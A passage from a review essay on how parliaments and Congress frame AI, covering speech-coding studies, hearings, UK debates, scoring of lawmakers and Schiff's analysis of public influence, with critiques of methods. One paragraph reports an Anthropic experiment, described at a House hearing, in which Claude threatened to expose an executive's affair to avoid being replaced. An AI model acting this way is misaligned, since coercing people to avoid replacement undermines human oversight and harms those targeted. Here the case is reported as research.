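| Radical left | About 90% | Under a third | Regulation and restriction |
| Greens | More than half the time, and more often than opportunity | Less often than threat | Regulation and enablement about equally |
| Social democrats | About as often as opportunity | About as often as threat | Enablement and investment |
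| Liberals, Christian democrats, conservatives, radical right | About a third | 80–86% | Enablement and investment |

The percentages cover only speeches with a clear view of AI's effects, and one speech can count in both columns.

In parliament, radical-right politicians talk about AI much as the mainstream right does, and mention threats only slightly more often. This is surprising because earlier research has repeatedly found that workers whose jobs are at risk from automation are more likely to vote for radical-right parties, so these parties might be expected to campaign against AI on those workers' behalf. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that AI fits easily into a story about national strength and the danger of falling behind, while workplace rules and employee protections fit less well with what these parties usually argue. That is plausible, though parliamentary speeches can't show what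 the same parties tell voters at rallies or on social media.

After allowing for party family, country and year, governing parties were somewhat more likely than opposition parties to describe AI as an opportunity and favour investment, and somewhat less likely to describe it as a threat and favour regulation. This may be because ministers have to answer for growth and for their own AI strategies. But the comparison doesn't follow individual parties as they enter or leave office, so it can't show that holding power changes a party's view.

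Spain, Chile, Belgium and Italy leaned more towards threat, while the United States, Canada, Taiwan and Germany leaned strongly towards opportunity. Taiwan and Singapore devoted the largest share of their speeches to AI and work, but leaving them out did not change the overall ranking of responses.

### Investment first, compensation almost nowhere

Across all 33 parliaments, enablement and investment made up 55.2% of the responses that speakers mentioned, regulation and restriction 21.8%, training 20.6% and compensation 2.3%. Speakers mentioned compensation only 125 times in more than three years, an average of fewer than four times per parliament.

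Two Canadian speeches from 2025 illustrate the gap. A Liberal linked public investment in AI to innovation and well-paid future jobs, while a New Democrat argued that AI could replace workers and linked this to employment insurance and income support. In Britain the same year, a Labour speaker acknowledged that AI would displace people and offered free training in response. Speeches linking job losses from AI to income support were rare everywhere, even on the left. Training came up at similar rates in every party family, perhaps because it suits both politicians who want to speed up AI adoption and those who want to protect workers from it.

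Chueri and Törnberg conclude that the conflict over AI is about whether governments should speed the technology up or limit it. Political economists had expected a later conflict, because much of their research on automation assumes that technology first creates losers and that parties then argue about how to support them. Chueri and Törnberg think the difference may arise because AI has not yet produced a large, stable group of losers who could organise and demand support. The count may also miss some demands for compensation, because politicians can argue for higher unemployment benefits without mentioning AI.

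To see what the broad labels covered, the researchers used software to group one-line English summaries of the speeches by similarity, then read examples to name the groups. These groups are rougher than the labels, which the human coders checked.

| Label | Main topics, as a share of that label |
|---|---|
| Threat | Lost jobs and income (53.1%); control in the workplace (19.5%); falling behind in the AI economy (14.8%); skills gaps (12.5%) |
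| Opportunity | Competitiveness and innovation (37.8%); productivity, new jobs and relief from labour shortages (34.9%) |
| Enablement and investment | Growth and national investment (39.1%); support for adoption and public services (31.3%); infrastructure and industrial strategy (17.2%); help for small firms (12.4%) |
| Regulation and restriction | Copyright, creative work and the media (36.1%); safeguards against job loss (27.2%); innovation-friendly regulation (23.7%); algorithmic management, platform work and human oversight (13.0%) |
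| Training | Retraining employees (45.6%); AI talent and research (28.9%); schools (25.5%) |
| Compensation | Income support (64.0%); shorter working hours (36.0%) |

About one in seven of the threats concerns competition, the fear that the country will fall behind in AI. A speaker with this fear counts as seeing a threat, as does a trade unionist worried about redundancies, though the two would probably want opposite policies. Some of the threats that right-wing parties mention may be about competition.

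Regulation is also a wider category than its name suggests. Its largest topic is the protection of musicians, writers and news publishers from AI companies that use their work, and nearly a quarter of it concerns rules designed not to hinder innovation. Concern about software that monitors and manages employees makes up 13% of the category, or:

21.8% × 13.0% ≈ 2.8% of all responses

That is only slightly more than compensation. Politicians often mentioned control in the workplace when they described the threat, but seldom when they proposed rules.

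The paper's strongest claim is that the mainstream and radical right want AI adoption without restrictions. The labels record what speakers mentioned, not what they opposed, so they don't quite support this. A conservative who calls for a national AI fund may accept strict limits on facial recognition. The wider sample also probably contains more calls for investment than a narrower one would, because it includes speeches linked to work only through productivity or public services. Chueri and Törnberg checked this by repeating the analysis with only the 3,076 directly relevant speeches. Compensation's share rose somewhat but remained small, so the broad ranking seems to hold.

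### Extinction, weapons and bias in parliamentary speech

Chueri and Törnberg sorted only the speeches about work, so their results don't measure how often members warned of extinction, autonomous weapons or biased decisions. Many such warnings must be among the other 14,094 candidate speeches, along with debates on health care and speeches the word lists caught by mistake. All AI subjects together made up 1.7% of speeches in early 2026, so extinction must have made up less than that, unless many speakers warned of it without using any of the listed words. The records also end in April 2026, before the new round of warnings that autumn, and they leave out committees and most upper houses.

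The University of Helsinki study covers a wider range of subjects, but only for Britain. Its researchers found 1,025 speeches mentioning AI between 2015 and July 2022. Four were from 2015 and more than 250 were from 2018, when Parliament debated a House of Lords committee's report on AI and the government announced a £1 billion deal with the industry. Chueri and Törnberg's approach would have captured little of what the Lords said.

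To find out what members were talking about, the researchers kept only the sentences that mentioned AI, since the rest of a speech was often about something else. Software sorted these sentences into four groups, which the researchers identified as health care, data protection, Brexit and industry. None of the four is a danger in itself. When the researchers read the debates, they found that much of the talk was about keeping Britain's industrial advantage. Competition was therefore the most visible of the familiar frames, though there was little sign of the arms race frame.

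They also compared the words used each year with those of the whole period:

- In 2016, members talked in general terms about robots and a "fourth industrial revolution", and in 2017 about automation and its consequences.
- In 2018 and 2019, the distinctive subjects were health care and the use of data.
- In 2020, the pandemic dominated even the sentences about AI.
- In 2021, members turned to defence, especially AUKUS, the security pact between Australia, Britain and the United States.
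- In 2023, the AI Safety Summit was the main subject.
- In 2024, attention moved to legislation, the responsibilities of developers and labels for AI-generated content.

Talk of automation came soon after CSET's jobs frame peaked in the American press in 2015. The sudden interest in defence came from members discussing what AI could do for Britain's armed forces within an alliance, so it is not weapons framing.

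A separate group of sentences about AI's risks appeared only when the researchers added material from December 2022 to April 2024, and it coincided with the summit at Bletchley Park. They see this as an encouraging sign that Parliament had started to take the risks seriously. Part of the change may come from how they collected the speeches. Up to July 2022 they included any speech that mentioned AI, but for the later period they took only debates with AI in the title, 501 speeches from 40 sessions. Members have more time to discuss AI's risks in a debate on AI than when they mention it in a debate on health. Applying the earlier rule to the later period would show how much of the rise remains. The study also treats risk as a single subject, so its published results don't separate extinction from fraud or discrimination.

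*Concept Navigation and Classification via Open-Source Large Language Model Processing* (Kubli, 2025) covers 133 European Parliament debates between 2000 and 2023 that mentioned AI, containing 5,019 speeches and 19,538 sentences. Kubli, a political scientist at the University of Zurich, wanted to test a method rather than trace the history of the debate. A language model summarised the sentences and proposed 83 frames, which he reduced to ten, plus a category for sentences with none. The ten include "AI Benefits", "AI Risks", "AI Ethics", "AI Regulation" and "AI Concerns".

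Two research assistants labelled 1,250 of the sentences. They agreed fairly well on whether a sentence contained a frame (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.73) and less well on which one it was (0.60), probably because a sentence expressing worry could belong under risks, concerns or ethics. Kubli then tested the model only on the 996 sentences where the assistants had agreed, which removed many of the hardest cases. The model chose the right frame 79% of the time.

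Even that may flatter it. Kubli reports an F1 score of 0.73, a precision of 0.40 (the proportion of the model's labels that were correct) and a recall of 0.74 (the proportion of the correct labels that it found). F1 normally follows from the other two:

F1 = 2 × (0.40 × 0.74) / (0.40 + 0.74) ≈ 0.52

The published figures are consistent only if he used different methods to average them across the frames. A precision of 0.40 would be a serious problem for anyone using the labels to count rare frames, because most of the sentences assigned to such a frame could be mislabelled.

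The main difficulty is that the categories are too broad, which better labels would not fix. A member who warned that AI could end humanity and one who warned that recruitment software rejects women would probably both come under "AI Risks".

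## What was said in hearings and debates, read closely

Researchers can read the exchanges to learn how a lawmaker gets from a danger to a remedy, and whose words the lawmaker is repeating. They can't learn either by counting speeches under a label such as "AI Risks". But reading takes far longer than a keyword search, so they read only a few hearings, and the results depend heavily on which ones.

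### Three shared stories in the Senate

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, read the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a subcommittee of the US Senate's Judiciary Committee held in 2023 and 2024. The hearings covered rules for AI, principles for regulation, legislation, journalism, election deepfakes and the views of industry insiders, and 21 witnesses testified over 15 hours. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented and grouped passages of one to six lines into themes, looking for beliefs about AI that company representatives voiced and senators shared. Three of these shared beliefs stood out.

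Almost everyone accepted that AI would bring enormous benefits. At the first hearing, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that he hoped the company's tools would one day help address climate change and cure cancer, but that current systems could not do so. At the second, the subcommittee's chairman, Senator Richard Blumenthal, named curing cancer among AI's productive uses without mentioning that limitation. Leach argues that benefits on this scale make almost any present harm look worth bearing.

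Many speakers also treated AI's progress as unstoppable. William Dally, chief scientist of the chip company Nvidia, told senators that the genie was out of the bottle, and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. In the remaining story, which Leach calls AI nationalism, American companies build technology with American values and must stay ahead of China.

Speakers used these beliefs to argue against particular kinds of regulation:

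| Kind of regulation | Speaker's argument |
|---|---|
| A pause in AI development | Blumenthal: it isn't going to happen, because the industry is in a gold rush |
| Rules for the technology itself | Christina Montgomery of IBM: Congress should regulate specific uses, so as not to hinder innovation |
| Rules like China's | Rijul Gupta of Deep Media, a deepfake-detection company: state control would harm the public |
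| Rules that also bind small firms and open-source projects | Altman: a new law must not stop them innovating |
| National-security limits | Dally: Congress must weigh them against keeping America's lead |

Several of these speakers still wanted regulation. Montgomery asked for rules on risky uses, and Gupta said that something had to be done. Blumenthal used the gold rush comparison partly to complain that too few "law enforcers" were preventing crimes. Leach concludes that Blumenthal's belief in inevitability led him to rule out any law that would meaningfully shape AI's development. The quotation supports a narrower reading, that Blumenthal thought a pause was unrealistic but still wanted rules. He made the remark at a hearing where two of the three witnesses, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed the letter calling for a pause.

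Leach describes the stories as passing from industry to senators. That fits the cancer example, which Altman raised one hearing before Blumenthal did. But Booker mentioned the genie at the first hearing, and Dally did not testify until the third. Senator Chris Coons also warned at the first hearing that China was building Communist Party values into its AI, and Gupta did not contrast China with the United States until the fifth. Senators probably held some of these beliefs before the hearings.

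The claim that witnesses "overwhelmingly" represented the technology industry is also doubtful. Leach writes that ten of sixteen did, but the paper's list has 21 names. Eight appear only as industry representatives. Three more, including Bengio, combined industry with research, and two had left the industry. The other eight came from universities, the news business and state government. Industry's share is therefore 38% if only the first eight are counted, and 62% if the three with research roles and the two who had left are included.

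Leach quotes no witness from the sixth hearing, where William Saunders, formerly of OpenAI, and other insiders testified. Leach also does not report how often anyone disputed the three stories. The study shows that senators heard these arguments and that some adopted them, but not how much of the 15 hours the arguments took up.

### Loss of control inside a race with China

Two years after the first of those hearings, members of the House of Representatives raised nearly every competing danger in 100 minutes. They did so on 25 June 2025, at a hearing of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) subtitled "Why U.S. AI Must Lead" (official transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025). The Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, opened by describing a new Cold War. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat, then showed a Chinese robot dog firing a machine gun, followed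 by a clip from the film *The Matrix* in which the last humans fight an AI army that has escaped their control.

One witness, the former Pentagon official Mark Beall, said that the United States was in two races. It was competing with China for commercial and military advantage, and all of humanity was racing "against time" to prepare for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Members fitted their own concerns around this:

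| Member | Danger | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Krishnamoorthi (Democrat) | AI that escapes human control | Nobody should release an American or Chinese system until they know it is safe |
| Seth Moulton (Democrat) | Autonomous weapons | The world needs an agreement like the Geneva Conventions, but America must win the race to get one |
| Shontel Brown (Democrat) | Workers left behind by automation | Training, because workers are America's greatest competitive advantage |
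| Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | AI that writes its own rules and escapes control | A red line for China, and victory in the race |
| Jill Tokuda (Democrat) | Any country, including the United States, losing control | Strong oversight and accountability |
| Ro Khanna (Democrat) | Fewer entry-level jobs | Ideas such as tax changes that favour hiring people over robots |

People at the same hearing used the risk of losing control of AI for opposite purposes. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, described an experiment in which the company gave its model Claude access to a fictional firm's emails. The emails showed that an executive planned to replace Claude and was having an affair, and in some runs Claude threatened to expose him. "We can manage this at home, but we can't manage this in China," Clark told the committee. He mainly concluded that Washington should tighten its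 controls on chip exports and pay for more safety testing.

Neal Dunn, a Republican, asked whether he should worry about this behaviour. Clark said no, because American companies publish such research and nobody would hear about similar behaviour in Chinese models. Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt much better.

Moran's exchange with Beall is harder to classify. Moran asked what line America could not let the Chinese cross. Beall answered that danger begins once an AI system can build its own successors, and he did not limit this to Chinese systems. Moran said he absolutely agreed, compared the line to the days when America became a superpower, and concluded that "we have to win this race". He accepted Beall's red line but applied it to a rival country rather than to the technology itself.

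Tokuda departed furthest from the hearing's premise when she asked whether a loss of control by any state, "including our own", could create an independent AI power that every country would have to deal with. Her time ran out before anyone could reply, so she asked for written answers.

In this hearing, Clark treated loss of control largely as a reason to stay ahead of China, while Tokuda treated it as a danger that staying ahead would not remove. In Entman's terms, they agreed on the problem but differed over its cause and remedy. A keyword search would mark the hearing as using both competition and extinction framing but miss this difference.

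Selective reading can mislead just as badly. In *Washington is waking up to AGI*, its account of that week, the AI newsletter Transformer acknowledged that the hearing was mostly about beating China. But it led with the most alarmed remarks, including the Republican Dusty Johnson's comment that the testimony must have "scared the hell out of" many members. In the transcript, Johnson immediately adds that America has got to win and asks whether putting data centres abroad is risky. Later he suggested that safety and speed were conflicting values. Clark disagreed, comparing safety research to the airbags and seat belts that make people willing to buy cars. Another witness, the defence strategist Thomas Mahnken, said that putting too much weight on safety could "absolutely" slow America down.

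The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Congress Asks Better Questions* that Clark repeatedly held back from telling members important things and emphasised lesser concerns. Clark did tell them, though, that AI systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a data center" could exist by late 2026 or early 2027.

### Many fears at once

By spring 2026 some members of Congress no longer tied their fears to China. Two House subcommittees held a roundtable on 16 April under the title "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". Rep. Eric Burlison's *Burlison and Timmons Announce Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence Influencing American Prosperity* (2026) promised a discussion of economic growth, competitiveness and "AI dominance". According to the Associated Press report in Newsday, members used it to air a long list of anxieties:

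- James Walkinshaw, a Democrat, worried that federal workers might be putting sensitive data into chatbots.
- William Timmons, a Republican, asked whether the law should forbid AI pornography that uses a real person's likeness.
- Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, objected to the government's use of AI in the war with Iran and to the technology's energy use.
- Dave Min, a Democrat, feared "a revolution on our hands" if Congress did not prepare for AI's effects.
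- Eli Crane, a Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether the AI race might mean "engineering our own destruction".

Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, replied to Crane that he did not think AI would kill us, though he wanted serious government funding for safety research. Beall, on the same panel, warned that America could lose its edge if Congress neglected national security.

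The Republican John McGuire feared that an AI system might stop American forces from taking lethal action because it had reached a "moral" conclusion. This is the reverse of the usual fear of killer robots, but software that counts mentions of AI and lethal force would treat the two as the same concern.

This account relies on quotations a reporter chose, and reporters tend to pick vivid ones. Burlison, who chaired one of the subcommittees, was delighted with AI in factories and compared it to *Star Trek*.

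British MPs covered a similar range on 10 December 2025, in a 90-minute debate on AI safety in Westminster Hall, where members discuss issues without voting (transcript republished by Parallel Parliament, 2025). Iqbal Mohamed, the independent MP who opened the debate, defined its subject as the possibility that AI could directly harm or kill people. He divided his speech into "the good, the bad and the potential end of the world", moving from medical scans to scams and lost jobs, and then to human extinction.

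Twelve other backbenchers then spoke, but only Ben Lake, of the Welsh party Plaid Cymru, made superintelligence his main subject. He wanted a worldwide ban on developing it until scientists could show how to control it. Sarah Russell, a Labour MP, began by noting that nobody fully understands the models, then turned to bias. She said AI tools suggest lower hourly rates to freelance women than to men. Others spoke about cloned voices in telephone scams, bots that fake public opinion, and companies that copy novelists' work without paying them. Neil Duncan-Jordan, also Labour, had proposed a levy on companies that replace large numbers of workers with AI, one of the rare demands for compensation in any parliament.

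The Conservative spokesman, Ben Spencer, rejected Lake's proposed remedy on grounds of competition, calling it naive at best to expect hostile states to observe international rules on AI development. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, mentioned neither extinction nor superintelligence in his reply. He said the government believed in regulating the vast majority of AI "at the point of use", which is close to what IBM's Montgomery had asked the Senate to do.

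Such rules suit a biased recruitment tool, because there is an employer to hold responsible, but they do much less about a system that escapes its developers before anyone uses it. Choosing whether to regulate uses or development therefore favours some descriptions of the danger over others, even when nobody in the debate mentions frames. In the House of Lords a month later, the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones asked the minister, Lord Leong, whether this approach gave a free pass to companies developing general-purpose AI. Lord Leong answered that the government was still working out at which level to regulate.

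### Who helped with the speeches

The Lords debate on 8 January 2026 shows how a campaign group's arguments can reach the parliamentary record. Its sponsor, the Conservative Lord Fairfax of Cameron, thanked ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, for helping him prepare his speech (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He asked the government to recognise publicly that superintelligence threatens humanity with extinction, to prevent its development in Britain and to seek an international ban.

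Another speaker, Labour's Baroness Ritchie, said ControlAI's advisers had told her that no technical solution to the risk was in sight. Three weeks later Labour's Lord Hunt of Kings Heath opened a second Lords debate, on an international moratorium, and also thanked the group for its support (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In the Commons, Mohamed had thanked two people from PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, and Russell had noticed ControlAI staff in the public gallery.

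Speakers also relied on the same evidence. Fairfax and the Conservative Lord Goldsmith both quoted the 2023 statement on extinction, Ritchie cited it, and Mohamed had quoted it in December. Goldsmith called it recent, though it was more than two and a half years old. Baroness Cass, an independent peer, said she could drop some of her quotations because others had already used them. A count of speeches mentioning extinction would record several separate voices, although they relied partly on one sentence and, in at least two cases, on help from one organisation.

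None of this makes the speakers insincere. Fairfax said he had first spoken on the subject as a peer in his twenties. Companies and charities also routinely brief legislators, and two peers in the same debate cited a paper from the Institution of Engineering and Technology. Acknowledging such help is voluntary, so other speakers on any side may have had similar help without mentioning it.

Not everyone accepted Fairfax's description of the danger. Baroness Kidron, an independent peer who has campaigned on children's safety online, praised him for raising the question but argued that Britain's growing dependence on American companies was a danger that would arrive much sooner. In her view, AI will evade control because people have designed systems in which "no one is responsible". Baroness Bennett, a Green, said there was a lot of hype about human-level AI and talked instead about a power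 cut that had just hit 45,000 Berlin households. She worried that flood warnings and other services that rely on AI would fail when the electricity did.

Fairfax had based his question on a warning by the head of MI5, the domestic security service, about AI systems that may evade human control. Leong quoted the same warning but said it was about responsibility, not panic or science fiction. He then described investment, skills training and the work of the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government.

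### Which hearings to read

The titles alone show how much a researcher's choice of hearing matters. House committees held at least three other public hearings on AI in 2025. *Converting Energy into Intelligence* (2025), held in April, was about electricity and America's global competitiveness. The Oversight Committee's *The Federal Government in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), held in June, was about the government. *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025), held by another subcommittee in September, was about the future of AI. A researcher who read only the April hearing would probably conclude that Congress saw AI mainly as a matter of power supply, while one who read only the China hearing would probably conclude that everyone was worried about loss of control.

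In Congress, the majority party largely decides which hearings take place. The minority can only request them, as Representative Greg Casar did in his *Letter to Speaker Johnson requesting AI hearings* after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models being tested had hacked other organisations. In Britain any member can apply for a short debate, which gives a few determined members more influence over what a chamber discusses. Those who attend usually already care about the subject.

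Some of the most important conversations have no transcript. During the two years that Leach studied, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer arranged three briefings for all senators and nine "AI Insight Forums", all closed to the public, according to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*. Leach's three stories may have been more or less common there than in public.

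Comparing the 2025 China hearing with the Senate hearings of 2023 and 2024 cannot show how Congress changed, because the hearings also differ in chamber, committee, majority party and subject.

### Scoring every member of Congress

Researchers can use language models to search for everything each politician has said in public, rather than choosing which hearings to read. Zephaniah Roe's *What Washington Says About AGI* (2026) did this for all of Congress in January 2026, for a few hundred dollars. Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the web for each member's statements on AI. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored the results for how seriously the member took AGI, how worried they were about risks to humanity as a whole, and how much they thought about AI in terms of China. Roe compared the scores with ideology ratings from GovTrack, a website that tracks Congress.

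Only about 20 members of Congress took AGI seriously, and ideology made no obvious difference to whether they did. Roe lists 21, made up of ten Democrats, ten Republicans and the independent Bernie Sanders. The parties differed more over what the danger was. Roe describes six of the ten Republicans as worried only or mainly about losing a race to China, compared with one of the ten Democrats.

Most of the members with the highest scores for existential risk were Democrats, although Roe thought the overall pattern looked mostly like noise. Members at both ideological extremes also seemed to worry more than moderates. A reader pointed out that this could be an illusion, since Congress has few moderates and few worriers, so a graph would show hardly anyone who was both.

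Roe acknowledged that summarising beliefs is subjective, GPT-4o's scores are noisy, and politicians change their minds. He checked many of the quotations and found few errors. Claude found no substantial quotations from 151 members, who are missing from the graphs, so a low total may partly reflect silence. Another reader, who works in policy, warned that some politicians speak well about an issue and then vote against every bill that addresses it.

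The June 2025 hearing provides a rough check on the list. Krishnamoorthi, Tokuda and Moran all spoke there and are on the list, though Roe notes that he had very little to go on for Tokuda. Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, is not on the list, although he said at the same hearing that the first country to reach superintelligence would probably become the superpower of the century. The method evidently missed at least one member who expects AI of that kind. Sitting on a committee that holds such hearings also gives members a chance to be quoted on the subject.

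NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI* reached a seemingly opposite result, finding a "strikingly partisan" divide. Its journalist sorted 256 representatives and senators by hand, according to whether their attitude to AI was positive, negative or mixed. The journalist emailed every member to check, interviewed ten and received statements from 38 more, but still called the method inherently subjective. The two findings are compatible, because a member can be enthusiastic about data centres and still think that human-level AI is near.

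The newest count is far higher than Roe's. Amram (2026), in *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?*, published on 19 November, graded the members of the Congress that will sit from January 2027. He gave an A or a B, meaning that they have made statements that take catastrophic risk from AI seriously, to 42 of the 100 senators and 120 of the 435 representatives. Claude graded everyone first. Amram then checked nearly all the senators and adjusted a few grades, but he checked the House less thoroughly, so the Senate figure is more reliable.

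Amram's list has 162 names and Roe's has 21, but the two used different criteria. Roe listed those who took AGI seriously. Amram listed those who had treated AI as a possible catastrophe, which a member could do after a single briefing on biological weapons. Amram's list also includes newly elected members.

Some of the increase is probably real. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported alarm on Capitol Hill in September after Anthropic insiders warned that AI could end humanity, and Amram could have graded what politicians said about it that week. Grading each member's statements from before and after September on the same scale would show how much of the rise came from new alarm and how much from an easier test.

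## Whether lawmakers follow the public and the press

Members of Congress who sounded alarmed about AI in September 2026 may have been answering worried voters, repeating the news or reacting directly to the insiders' warnings. Grading their statements cannot show which. That requires data tracking the public, the press and lawmakers over the same period. The main study with such data on AI is Schiff's, which covers January 2017 to December 2019.

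Schiff used 4.9 million tweets with the hashtag #AI to represent the public and 5,773 *New York Times* articles to represent the press. Members of Congress sent about 1.1 million tweets in those years, of which 1,477 concerned AI. Schiff then used keyword lists to identify three frames: innovation (growth and new business), ethics (bias, privacy, safety and lost jobs) and competition (China, Russia and military rivalry).

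| Source | Texts about AI | Innovation | Ethics | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public (#AI tweets) | 4,895,518 | 18.9% | 5.0% | 3.9% |
| Members of Congress | 1,477 | 28.2% | 28.0% | 12.7% |
| *New York Times* | 5,773 | 89.6% | 67.9% | 68.5% |

Governments and campaigners often say that the public should help shape AI policy, especially on ethics. Schiff reasoned that if lawmakers acted on this, public concern about ethics would influence Congress more than public excitement about innovation.

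### Congress takes up ethics

At the start of 2017, members of Congress hardly mentioned ethics or competition when they tweeted about AI. By the end of 2019, ethics appeared in about half of their AI tweets, ahead of innovation, and competition in about a quarter. The ethics frame also became more common in *The New York Times*, rising from around 70% of AI articles to more than 90%. Among #AI users it rose only slightly, from 5–6% to 8%.

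Schiff sees a possible divide between the public and the elite, but part of the gap comes from how he collected the tweets. He counted citizens' tweets only if they carried #AI, but counted lawmakers' tweets if they matched a much longer list of terms, including "algorithm", "facial recognition" and "deepfake". A senator's tweet about facial recognition could therefore be included without the hashtag, while a voter's could not.

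The trend in Congress also depends on few people. Only 291 members tweeted about AI, and 42 did so ten times or more. Talk of ethics also did not turn directly into policy. *Looking through a policy window*, Schiff's companion study of federal AI policy, describes ethics advocates as partly successful, with their concerns added to the usual economic and strategic aims.

### Testing who moves first

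Schiff counted the texts week by week and tested the link between each pair of groups in two ways. The same-week test asks whether Congress tweets more about AI in weeks when the public does. Interest in AI grew almost everywhere in these years, and any two growing series look related, so in most cases he compared changes from one week to the next. He also adjusted for the tendency of an unusual week to affect the weeks after it, using what statisticians call an ARIMA model. The core is an ordinary regression:

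Congress's tweets = constant + β × public tweets + error

The lag test, or vector autoregression, tries to predict each series from the recent past of all three:

Congress this week = a × Congress in earlier weeks + b × public in earlier weeks + c × newspaper in earlier weeks + error

If b is clearly above zero, public tweets help predict what Congress will do next, beyond what Congress's past behavior predicts. This doesn't prove that the tweets influence Congress, because something else could have moved the public first and Congress a week later.

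In the same-week test, a rise of one standard deviation (a typical fluctuation) in public tweets went with 1.49 more AI tweets by Congress. Schiff puts Congress's weekly average at 6.66, so the increase is:

1.49 / 6.66 ≈ 22.4%

The table gives the same calculation for every pair and frame. An asterisk marks results that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| When this group says more | This group changes by | All AI | Innovation | Ethics | Competition |
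|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Congress | 22.4%* | 20.2%* | 13.1% | 3.7% |
| *New York Times* | Congress | 13.1%* | 18.0%* | 13.6% | 3.7% |
| Congress | *New York Times* | 8.5%* | 9.0%* | 6.1% | 1.2% |
| Congress | Public | 2.4%* | 1.7%* | 2.8% | 1.4% |
| Public | *New York Times* | 0.9% | 6.7% | 3.3% | −2.0% |
| *New York Times* | Public | −0.1% | 0.3% | 1.9% | −0.9% |

The lag test gave similar results. Earlier public tweets accounted for 9–10% of the variation in Congress's AI tweets, and earlier newspaper coverage accounted for 4–5%, although the newspaper effect fell just short of statistical significance. Congress had no detectable effect on the public. Schiff concludes that the public leads Congress on AI, but only when people talk about AI in general or about innovation.

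### Problems with the direction of influence

The 22.4% is probably too high. It is based on an average of 6.66 tweets a week from Congress, but 1,477 tweets over 157 weeks come to 9.4 a week, which makes the increase about 16%. The newspaper's figures have the same problem. Its 5,773 articles come to 37 a week, but the effect sizes are based on 18.6. Schiff's article does not explain the difference.

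A bigger difficulty is the contrast between 22.4% in one direction and 2.4% in the other, which looks like strong evidence that influence runs from the public to Congress. Within a single week, a regression cannot tell who moved first, and the two percentages are close to being one finding on two scales:

percentage effect ≈ correlation × (typical fluctuation of the responding series / its average)

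Congress sends so few tweets about AI that its weekly total varies widely, while the public's weekly total of 31,000 is much steadier. If, for illustration, the correlation were 0.3 and the weekly total typically varied by 75% of its average for Congress and 8% for the public, the effects would be 22.5% and 2.4%. That is almost exactly what Schiff found, and it would hold regardless of who was influencing whom. The significance levels are also nearly the same in both directions (p = 0.003 and 0.002).

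The evidence on whether the public leads lawmakers or follows them therefore comes from the lag test, and it is thin. When Schiff reran the regressions with only the public tweets of one, two or three weeks earlier, the effects shrank and lost significance. The vector autoregression does show the public leading, but the technique he used to trace the effects must credit any movement the series share within a week to one of them, so the result can depend on the order in which the researcher enters them. Schiff also reports that the same-week link mattered more than earlier weeks. Lawmakers may well respond within days, as he argues, but weekly totals can't show it, and Congress sent little more than one AI tweet a day, too few for a daily test.

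One of his robustness checks also gives inconsistent results. When he analyzed members individually, a rise in public tweets went with 1.10 extra AI tweets a week across all 639 members, but 6.23 among the 306 who tweeted most. For both to hold, the other 333 members would have had to send about five fewer AI tweets in the same weeks, and they hardly tweeted about AI at all. The link is positive and significant in both versions, but its size is unreliable.

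### Did Congress listen on innovation and not on ethics?

Schiff's finding about ethics is the most relevant to the bias framing, but the data don't really support it. Public tweets on innovation were associated with 0.46 extra innovation tweets by Congress a week, and public tweets on ethics with 0.26 extra ethics tweets. Only the innovation result is statistically significant, but the published p-values imply a margin of error of roughly 0.5 around the difference of 0.20, if the two errors are independent. The data are too sparse to show that lawmakers responded more to one topic than to the other. The estimate for competition is tiny, but its margin of error includes an effect of about 20%.

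Experimental evidence also gives little reason to think lawmakers ignore ethics. *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) found that ethical and economic framing engaged state legislators equally.

Because the test compares weekly changes, it also leaves out the largest shift in the data, the rise of ethics from almost nothing to half of Congress's AI tweets. The method removes trends, so it would not detect slow persuasion by academics, civil-rights groups or committee staff.

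The newspaper results by frame are even less informative, because the keyword lists match nearly every long article. The innovation list includes "change", "growth", "business" and "rise". The competition list includes "China", "war" and "ahead", and it found that frame in 3,957 *New York Times* articles over three years. Imbrie and colleagues used a much stricter list and found 105 articles over nine years. Since nine in ten of the paper's AI articles count as innovation, its 18.0% effect on Congress largely repeats the result for all AI coverage. Schiff checked his lists by hand on 2,000 tweets, and they did well, but he did not check them on the articles.

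### Outside events and missing actors

A single event could also prompt enthusiasts, members of Congress and reporters to discuss AI at the same time, as President Trump's launch of the American AI Initiative in February 2019 might have done. Schiff acknowledges that his models leave out such events, but he thinks there may be few outside influences beyond what lawmakers and the public learn from the media and from each other. If big events were driving all three groups, public tweets and newspaper coverage should have moved together. They did not, which supports his view. Smaller events could still link two of the groups, such as a hearing that #AI users followed but the newspaper did not cover.

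Looking only at the public and the press leaves out the president, which is a serious omission. Representative Seth Magaziner, a Democrat, told NOTUS that Trump's hands-off approach at the start of his second term "really set things back in Congress". Experts are left out too, although Bruinsma and colleagues found that academics led the debate on Sweden's opinion pages. The economy may also matter. In Niskanen Center's *Making AI Policy*, Chinnu Parinandi says that from 2018 to 2022 American states were less likely to adopt AI policies when inflation or unemployment rose.

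The study also predates the extinction debate, and its categories would fit that debate poorly. "Humanity", "threat", "fear" and "safe" are all on the ethics list, so the study would put a warning that AI could kill everyone in the same frame as a complaint about biased hiring software. It would count a call to ban killer robots as competition, because "weapon" and "lethal" are on the competition list. Schiff notes that a separate "AI safety" frame has gained ground in the 2020s.

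### Who leads on other issues

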